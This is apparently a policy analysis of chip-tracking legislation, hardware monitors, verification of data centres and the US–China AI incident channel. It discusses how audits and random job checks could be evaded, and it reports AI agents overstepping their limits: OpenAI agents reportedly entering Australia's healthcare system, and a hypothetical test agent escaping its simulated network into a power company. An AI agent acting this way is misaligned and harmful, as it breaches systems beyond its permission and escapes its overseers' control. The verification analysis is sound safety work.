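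Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that Foster also plans a further-reaching bill, under which every advanced chip would need a licence to operate and would have to verify it before connecting. The table compares these proposals as they stood in early December 2026.

| Proposal | What it would require | Power to disable chips | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
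| Chip Security Act, May 2025 text | A security mechanism on exported chips within 180 days | A study of ways to modify diverted chips | Later texts replaced it |
| Chip Security Act, June 2026 text | Audits, company statements, pings or another reliable check within a year | Not required, not forbidden | A version awaited final votes in the defence bill |
| Fleet Intelligence | Foreign neoclouds install Nvidia's reporting software | None declared; the program only reads data | Announced, without a start date |
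| Foster's licensing plan | Each chip verifies a licence before it connects | Yes, if the issuer refuses a licence | Planned for 2027 |

Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed had agreed to put the Chip Security Act in the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) describes the two companion bills that will accompany the act as controls on sales of chips and chipmaking equipment, so they add no monitoring devices.

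All of this serves American export control, and a rival would find it one-sided. Huizenga's text exempts chips inside the United States, so China could not use it to learn anything about American data centres. The audits may also be easy to evade. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), by a blogger without legal training, points out that the bill requires only "periodic" audits, and a smuggler who knows the date can prepare. Rehman also thinks that the department's records of chips could later help to verify a treaty. That would work only if the other side trusted the American government's records or could check them against its own.

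### How a monitor could become a weapon

A location record can serve as a list of targets. Huizenga's text would let the Commerce Department record the location and current user of every exported chip it covers. Harack and colleagues note that states can already track the broad outlines of each other's investment in computing and power without cooperation, so a large data centre is rarely a secret. The record would also show who is using which chips, and in which building. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy also worries that an attacker who found a flaw in the mechanism could locate chips in sensitive American and allied systems. The exemption for chips inside the United States removes some of that danger but does not protect allied systems.

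A monitor can also reveal sensitive information about the work it observes. Software that only reads data cannot send a chip any commands, but the data may show when the chip's owner is training a new model and how large the effort is. Some proposed devices would read much more. For example, a monitor that saves snapshots of a chip's memory could capture part of a model's weights or a hacking test built on zero-days. The host would then have to trust whoever held the snapshots not to misuse them, just as a company must trust an evaluator who has read its files.

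In a crisis, the most alarming possibility is that the supplier could turn the chips off. It would not need a hidden switch if the chips already depended on licences. If each licence lasted T days and the renewal dates were evenly spread, then t days after the issuer stopped renewing them the share of chips out of action would be

t/T

If renewals stopped, half of a data centre's chips would stop working within 15 days under 30-day licences, but only about 4% would under one-year licences. Longer licences therefore protect an honest host from blackmail, but they also let a smuggler use a stolen chip for longer. Foster has not said how long his licences would last or how the system would treat a chip that is already running.

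If the supplier can update a harmless monitor's software remotely, a later update could add a command to stop the chip. The host could read the source code of an open program such as Nvidia's, but it would have to inspect every update and confirm that the machines were running the version it had read. Even a device that only guards itself against tampering may be dangerous. One design in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* would destroy a chip if its enclosure detected an attempt to open it. Anyone who could trigger that response falsely could destroy a data centre's chips.

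### How an information barrier works

For decades, nuclear inspectors have had to measure secret objects. A radiation detector can help confirm that a container holds a warhead, but its full readings may also reveal how the warhead works. An information barrier puts the detector and a simple computer in one sealed box. The computer compares the reading with an agreed standard and shows the inspector only a green or red light.

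Inspectors sometimes need to make only a cruder distinction. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* notes that the Soviet SS-20 missile, which the 1987 treaty banned, had the same first stage as the permitted SS-25, so inspectors used neutron readings to tell the two apart.

Britain and Norway began researching such inspections together in 2007. Norway has no nuclear weapons, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids Britain from helping it make any, so Norwegian inspectors could not see the raw readings from a British warhead. Engineers from both countries designed an information barrier that used gamma rays to check for weapons-grade plutonium and showed the result with a light.

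In a 2009 exercise in Norway, Britain and Norway swapped roles. Norway played an imaginary nuclear power dismantling a weapon, Britain played the inspectors, and a cobalt source stood in for plutonium. A second exercise, in Britain in 2010, focused on managed access under the security rules of a nuclear weapons site. The exercises suggested that inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons could follow an object through dismantlement without learning its design, provided both sides negotiated the procedures in detail beforehand. Trust in the equipment remained a harder problem, because a host is unlikely to let a device leave after it has measured a real warhead, so the inspectors can't take it home to check for tampering. Britain and Norway are also allies, and the exercises did not show how well the procedures would work against a host determined to cheat.

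Random selection partly addresses the risk of tampering with the measuring equipment. The two sides build several identical devices and choose at random which to use and which to take apart before the measurement. Suppose there are ten devices, with one to be used and five to be dismantled. If the host has tampered with one, there is a 10% chance that it will be used, a 50% chance that the inspectors will take it apart, and a 40% chance that it will be left over. Tampering with more devices does not help the host. With three altered devices, the chance that one is used and none of the others is dismantled falls to 5%. These figures assume that the inspectors can recognise tampering and that neither side controls the draw. The host also needs this protection, since the inspectors might have hidden a transmitter in one of the devices.

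The difficulty with AI is finding something to measure. According to the Help Net Security article, a model's code and weights give no external sign of what the model will do, but computing leaves a measurable footprint. A sealed device could therefore show a green light if a data centre had used no more computing than the parties agreed. It could not show what the computing was for, or detect hidden equipment like the antennas reportedly concealed in UNSCOM's camera relays.

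### Designs for monitored data centres

Harack and colleagues make four deliberately pessimistic assumptions: that developers can train large models across many small data centres, that better algorithms quickly reduce the computing a dangerous model needs, that armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and that treaties may have to cover that work. They would combine narrow-purpose verification hardware inside ordinary data centres with a neutral data centre, like the one they propose for evaluations, where the parties could check one another's computing without exposing it.

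The MIRI paper puts more weight on access. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none were removed. The host would then keep a register of what its chips did, a procedure called compute accounting. If a site runs 1,000 chips for a 720-hour month, the host must account for 720,000 chip-hours. If inspectors can verify 700,000 of them, at most 20,000 could have gone to secret training. That may be too little to train a large model but plenty for an existing model to break into a company's computer systems.

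Limiting the chips' connections would reveal less about the work. MIRI's example is a group of 128 chips with fast links to one another and a very slow link to everything outside. The slow link can carry the text that a model produces, but not the huge volume of data that groups of chips exchange when they train a model together. If the link carried 400 kilobytes a second, sending one terabyte would take about 29 days. Inspectors would need physical access but would not have to read any code. The limit would also slow the theft of a large model, but it would hardly hinder a hacking agent, which can work by sending text.

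MIRI also describes a secure processor that would sit beside each AI chip. It could compare the chip's memory with the declared work and control which other chips the chip can communicate with. This would give inspectors much better evidence than a count of chips. But anyone who took over the processors would also have more power to spy on the data centre or cut its chips off from each other.

Rivals who fear attack would be safer with a monitor that is separate from the AI chip and unable to command it. This could be a network tap, a device that copies the traffic passing between machines. One-way equipment would carry the copy to a checking computer in the same building. The equipment has a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so no command could travel back. The checking computer would need its own information barrier, because the one-way link would otherwise be well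 suited to stealing data. A tap would also miss work that stays inside one machine, and it couldn't read encrypted traffic without the keys.

Each side could install its own signing key in the monitor, so that neither could forge a report or approve a software update alone. The monitor would not be able to shut anything down. If it found a violation, the governments would have to decide what to do, and the forbidden work might continue in the meantime. This is a drawback, but a host is much more likely to accept a device that can only report on it.

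People on site would still have to check seals, cables and the monitors themselves. MIRI's researchers argue that physical access can often substitute for technology that does not yet exist. Harack and colleagues want checks that can protect even military secrets, which makes their plan easier for a security service to accept but slower to build. Coe and Vaynman's model supports the slower plan, because inspectors who see a whole data centre learn a lot that would help their country in a conflict.

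The estimates of readiness below date from November 2024 for MIRI and from 2025 for Harack and colleagues.

| Method or goal | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras to count and watch chips | Possible immediately, if hosts give access | MIRI |
| Remote location checks | Probably need chips that resist tampering better | MIRI |
| Limits on connections between groups of chips | Minor changes to existing technology | MIRI |
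| A secure processor beside the AI chip | One version designed and tested in under two years, then fitted to existing chips | MIRI |
| Verified rules for computing in data centres | Not today; yes after five years of serious effort | Harack and colleagues |
| Detecting and responding to computing emergencies | Not today; maybe after five years of serious effort | Harack and colleagues |

MIRI's researchers add that the vast majority of the methods they studied need years of research before anyone could use them. Both teams assume serious political commitment, so their estimates are of how long the work would take once governments decided to do it.

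### Checking a random sample of jobs

Two states that share a test cluster could check a random sample of its work, since they could not review everything it runs. The MIRI paper describes how a verifier might re-run some of a data centre's declared work on computers that both sides trust. The host would first deposit a fingerprint of every job's code, data and result, so that it couldn't rewrite a job after learning the inspectors had chosen it. Both sides would contribute to the random draw. The trusted computers would then repeat the chosen jobs and compare the results.

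If a share f of all jobs is misused and inspectors check n jobs at random, the chance of catching at least one misused job is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of jobs are misused, 300 random checks have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one of them. The number of checks needed depends mainly on how rare the misuse is, and hardly at all on the size of the cluster. For 95% confidence, 29 checks are enough if one job in ten is misused, but about 3,000 are needed if it is one in a thousand.

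Random checks are strong protection against someone who needs to run many forbidden jobs, such as a state that secretly trains a model over several weeks, but poor protection against a single attack. If the cluster runs 30,000 jobs a month and only one is misused, 300 random checks have a 1% chance of finding it. Inspectors should therefore check all the jobs that could do the most harm, such as those that run a model without safeguards, and sample the rest.

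Hacking tests are also hard to repeat. An agent's next step depends on how the simulated network responds, so the host would have to store those responses along with the job. AI chips may round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next, so the comparison has to allow for small differences, and a cheat could try to hide within that allowance. And the trusted computers have to exist first, which the MIRI paper calls "a tall order".

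### Jobs that look legitimate and machines nobody declared

The formula assumes that inspectors recognise a misused job when they check it. If they do so only with probability q, the chance of catching at least one becomes

1 − (1 − fq)ⁿ

With f = 1% and n = 300 as before, the chance of detecting misuse falls from 95% to 78% if inspectors recognise half of the misused jobs they check, and to 3% if they recognise only one in a hundred.

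For hacking work, q is quite likely to be low. If a state declares a test on a simulated hospital network that is really a copy of a foreign hospital's network, the re-run will match, because the state declared exactly the code it ran. Only someone who could identify the hospital would see the problem. Inspectors could ask where each simulated network came from, but an honest state testing its own hospitals would have good reason not to answer.

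Sampling cannot detect attacks run on undeclared machines. If a state runs its honest tests on the shared cluster and its attacks in another building, f is zero for the jobs that inspectors can sample, and checking every one would find nothing. Inspectors would need to know how many chips the state has in total, which is why the MIRI paper recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres. The American location proposals would cover only part of the supply, since they leave out chips inside the United States and those that other countries design for themselves.

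Tracking could also miss a small site used for hacking, because a few chips missing from a national inventory could be an accounting error. MIRI's researchers think interviews and whistleblower protections would be effective for verifying many kinds of claim. An engineer who has worked in the second building could reveal activity there that sensors in the first can't detect. However, the state that owns both buildings would have good reason to see a rival's interviews with its engineers as attempts to recruit spies.

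## The US–China incident channel and the exchange of testing practice

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed on a channel for telling each other about AI incidents, and on further talks. They have not agreed to inspect each other's data centres or test each other's models. In November Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary who leads the talks for Washington, said he also expected the two countries to exchange practices for testing advanced models. By late November neither government had explained how it could check what the other told it.

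### From the Beijing summit to Shenzhen

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman quoted in The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing*. On 20 September, Bessent met Chinese officials in New York and proposed an alert system for AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the proposal left out chip export controls and that Beijing had not said whether it would accept.

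The meeting was part of the two countries' trade negotiations. A spokesman for China's Commerce Ministry, quoted in Yicai's *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下 双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026), called it their first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism. (The Biden administration had held separate talks on AI with China in Geneva in 2024.)

On 26 September, after a summit in Washington, both governments announced that they would set up the channel and hold another AI dialogue in November. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) described the Chinese statement as one page long and light on details. The two countries also planned to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

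In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said they had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report, gave 27 November as the date of the next AI dialogue. That date comes from a single report, so it is uncertain whether the officials met as planned. The presidents expect to meet again in December at a Group of 20 meeting in Florida, according to Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*.

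### How the American and Chinese accounts differ

The two governments described the September agreement in similar terms, as The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* points out. They differ more on what the talks are for and on what the presidents said in Shenzhen.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence", which the White House said both leaders had agreed to use | The foreign ministry still announced a "China-US AI Dialogue" |
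| Purpose of the dialogue | Includes exchanging practices for testing models | An exchange of views on AI's risks and benefits |
| Human control, discussed in Shenzhen | Humans must always take part in major military decisions | AI must always remain under human control |

The American account of the military understanding comes from Bessent's 20 November interview with CNBC, reported in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes it. Xi's published remarks, in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), concern AI in general, and Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* found no specific limits on military systems in the Chinese foreign ministry's account. The presidents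 may well have agreed on this in conversation, but an oral understanding that only one side has described gives the other side's officers little guidance.

Even a written rule on human control would do little to stop anyone from repurposing a test. A general who ordered an AI agent to attack a power company would be following the rule, because a human made the decision. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

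### What the channel still lacks

Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, asked whether an "incident" would mean a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI, or a market crash. Bessent spoke of "serious" incidents, while the Chinese foreign ministry's September wording covers AI incidents without that qualification. If the threshold were low, officials would receive many warnings about harmless events and might stop reading them carefully. A high threshold would let the company or government responsible decide that an intrusion was too minor to mention.

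An incident in Australia shows why the threshold matters. In June 2026 OpenAI's agents got into the country's healthcare system and nearly reached private medical records, according to Channel 4 News' *Comparing 2026 AI race to 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis* (2026). OpenAI discovered this in August and told the Australian government in September. A rule that covered only actual harm might never have required OpenAI to report the incident. Even a broad rule would not have produced a warning in June, because OpenAI did not yet know about the incident.

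EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that public statements also don't reveal who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The Treasury is an odd choice for this job. A Treasury official could call an AI company quickly, but might not know about a secret American intelligence operation, and so could wrongly assure Beijing, in good faith, that nobody had ordered an attack. An intelligence officer would be more likely to know, but Beijing would have less reason to believe him.

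Because the channel is linked to trade negotiations, a trade dispute that led either side to suspend them could also cut off the people who are supposed to pass on warnings. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, and China objected. The planned military memorandum might provide a second route for warnings, but experts have questioned how well the existing military channel works in a fast-moving crisis, according to BOL News' *US-China military AI race raises alarm over nuclear escalation*.

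The US and Chinese governments have not said what evidence should accompany a warning. Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* describes two kinds of warning that the channel might carry. One reports that someone has detected a rogue AI system, and the other that the sender's own system has done something that could look like an attack. The first kind is easier to believe because both countries have reason to want the rogue system stopped. With the second, the receiver has to accept that the action was not an attack on the word of the country it has most reason to suspect.

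### LaRoche's argument

Christopher LaRoche, a researcher, addressed this second kind of warning in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists on 15 November. He called an AI hotline "a step in the right direction", as quoted by The Straits Times. But if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure, he thought it unclear how Beijing or Washington could assure the other that this was not a deliberate attack.

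Zilan Qian of GovAI told Channel 4 News that the US and Chinese governments need a way to convince each other that an AI agent acted on its own. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing said the danger grows as trust falls, because people would not know whether a model had malfunctioned or someone had acted deliberately.

The Hugging Face break-in supports LaRoche, because OpenAI did not know for several days that it was responsible. But to hold off retaliating, a government needs only enough evidence to make waiting seem safer than striking back, not certainty that the intrusion was accidental. The two sides could agree in advance on what that evidence should be.

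### A hypothetical warning

Suppose an American company is testing the hacking ability of an unreleased model. One of its agents leaves the simulated network and enters the computers of an electricity company in a Chinese province. It copies staff passwords and maintenance records but does not touch the equipment that controls the power supply. The American company notices nine hours later, stops the test and calls the Treasury, which sends a warning to Beijing.

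| What the American side could disclose | What the Chinese side could check | What would remain unproved |
|---|---|---|
| When the agent connected, and from which machines | Whether the times and machines match the electricity company's own records | Whether other machines took part |
| Which passwords and files it copied | Whether access records show the same files | Whether anyone kept a copy |
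| That the test has stopped | Whether the listed machines have stopped connecting | Whether the model is running elsewhere |
| The test's instructions, if the company deposited a fingerprint of them beforehand | Whether the file matches the fingerprint | Whether anyone gave other orders |
| The software flaw that the agent used | Whether the flaw exists in its own systems | Whether American agencies already knew of it |
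| A statement that nobody ordered an attack | Nothing directly | Whether the statement is true |

The first three items should go out at once, because the electricity company can use them to protect itself, but the last should wait. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, who took part in an unofficial dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua, has proposed a military hotline on which officials could say whether an unexpected operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. After nine hours, the honest answer would be "under investigation", because a confident denial that later proved wrong would make every later warning less credible.

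How much should Beijing believe the message? Let p be the chance, in Beijing's view before the warning, that the intrusion was an accident. Let a be the chance that Washington would send such a warning after an accident, and b the chance that it would send the same warning to cover a deliberate attack. Then

chance of an accident, given the warning = ap / [ap + b(1 − p)]

Suppose an intrusion is equally likely to be an accident or a deliberate attack (p = 50%), and Washington would send a warning after 90% of accidents (a = 90%). If it would also send one after 60% of attacks (b = 60%), a warning raises the chance that the intrusion was an accident only to 60%. A bare apology is weak evidence for this reason, since an attacker loses little by sending one. A warning with enough detail to shut the intruder out would ruin a real attack, so Washington might send it after only 10% of attacks (b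 = 10%). Receiving it would then raise the chance of an accident to 90%. A warning is also more convincing if it arrives before the victim has noticed the intrusion, because an attacker would have no reason to reveal itself.

However, a patient attacker might give up one intrusion to protect a more valuable one that the victim has not found. Beijing should therefore also check machines that are not on the American list, even if every detail on the list proves correct.

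The disclosures also carry risks for the sender. If Washington describes the software flaw, it gives Beijing a way into every unrepaired system that runs the same software, including American ones. Washington could instead tell the software's maker first and send the electricity company only instructions for protecting itself. If Chinese testers found a flaw, China's rules on undisclosed flaws would stop them from describing it to Washington, so the governments would have to agree on an exception before an emergency.

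The receiver can give away secrets by replying. If Beijing answers that the electricity company had already blocked the agent, Washington learns how good the company's defences are. If Beijing asks what else the agent copied, Washington learns that the defences are poor. Beijing could avoid this by acknowledging the message, comparing the records privately and later saying only whether they match.

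Either side could also misuse the channel. A false warning might lead the receiver to disconnect an important network, or to reveal by its reaction which systems it considers most valuable. The receiver should therefore confirm a warning from its own records before taking any disruptive or revealing step, and should never install software that the sender supplies. Checking first would slow the response to a genuine emergency, but the receiver could still cancel a list of stolen passwords immediately, since this causes little disruption.

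Practice would help with much of this. According to CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025), more than 30 Chinese and American participants met in Dubai in November 2025, worked through risk management in specific scenarios, and discussed what each side means by "loss of control". The talks were unofficial, so they could clarify the vocabulary but not commit either government to producing its logs.

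### How friendly governments test together

The exchange of testing practice that Bessent expects could reduce the number of accidents that need a warning. The international network of AI safety institutes, which first met in November 2024, is an existing model for such an exchange. Its ten founding members included the United States, Britain, Singapore, Japan and the European Union, but not China.

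For the network's first joint test, American, British and Singaporean specialists examined Llama 3.1 405B, a model whose weights Meta had already published. They tested its academic knowledge, its performance in several languages, and whether it invented facts about a text it was given. A second exercise, which the network reported in June 2025, compared how well two models' safeguards worked in ten languages. These included Mandarin, although no Chinese institute took part. The participants translated the test prompts, and people checked the automatic grader's verdicts.

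The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents and came closer to the subject of attack. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cybersecurity. The tasks came from public benchmarks. The participants said they were more interested in how to run such tests reliably than in how the models scored.

The institutes pooled translations, test settings, human judgements and experience of what goes wrong. They could also use open software such as Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot. None of the three exercises required sharing zero-days or giving every member an unreleased model with its safeguards off. Governments kept that kind of work in smaller groups. When the American and British institutes tested OpenAI's o1 together before its release in December 2024, the British institute used some privately developed hacking challenges,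 which were not included in the public report.

The exercises are a useful precedent for rivals because participants learned something without having to share secrets. A Chinese institute can already download Inspect and Moonshot, so a joint exercise using them would not give it any new software. But the exercises provide little evidence about trust between rivals, because the members were mostly allies or close partners and had no particular reason to fear that another member would falsify a score.

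### Why elicitation methods are harder to share

The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, published in May 2025, argues that some safety advances give nobody much of a competitive edge, so rivals can work on them together, much as Boeing and Airbus cooperate on aviation safety. It lists certain verification methods, risk-management standards and risk evaluations as possible areas for this cooperation. The paper grew out of a conference of more than 100 participants from 11 countries, including the United States and China.

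Elicitation methods fit this principle badly because, as Bucknall and colleagues warn, they can help a rival. The receiver can apply a new method to its own models the same day, and the sender can't take it back. Sharing a test question about hacking is less sensitive, because knowing the question doesn't give the receiver the skill to answer it.

Keeping testing methods secret is also risky. If Chinese testers use weak elicitation, they may judge a model harmless when a determined user could make it dangerous. Agents running on the model, or criminals who rent it, might then attack American systems. The United States and China therefore each have some interest in the other's testers being good at their work.

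The two countries could compare the strength of their testing methods without sharing them. Each would test the same openly available model on the same public hacking tasks, using its own best methods for eliciting the model's abilities. Each would deposit a fingerprint of its score before seeing the other's, so that neither could adjust its own afterward. If the Chinese team scored 62% and the American team 48%, the Americans would know that their methods understated the model's ability on these tasks by at least 14 percentage points. They could then treat their own results more cautiously or look for a better method.

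A team could manipulate such a comparison by holding back and reporting a low score to hide its skill. A high score is harder to fake if the team must show the solved tasks, though the solutions could reveal part of its method. Even an honest high score would show a rival that a better method exists and is worth looking for. Testers could learn from the comparison that they are missing something, but they could not use it to confirm that either country had disclosed its full ability.

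### Who expects to gain from the exchange

Supporters of technical talks want them for different reasons. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis begins. Former American officials quoted in Chow (2026), *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, make the more self-interested case that the talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. This argument may persuade sceptics in Congress, but it gives Chinese officials a good reason to say as little as possible, which is the problem Coe and Vaynman describe.

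The opposing fear is that cooperation helps a rival catch up. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, and he has argued that whoever wins in AI wins overall. China has a related fear and has suggested, according to Tom's Hardware, that slowing development, as some American companies want, could be a way of holding back Chinese AI. These objections are strong against sharing elicitation methods or slowing research, but much weaker against sharing a list of stolen passwords or running a joint test on public tasks, which would hardly change who is ahead.

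Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told AFP that a grand bargain or an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He also thought Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to permit talks. If Chan is right, that willingness could fade as China catches up, so the governments would do better to settle definitions, staffing and the evidence for a warning while the talks are still easy to defend at home. None of these needs a treaty, and officials could test them by sending each other a practice warning about an invented intrusion.
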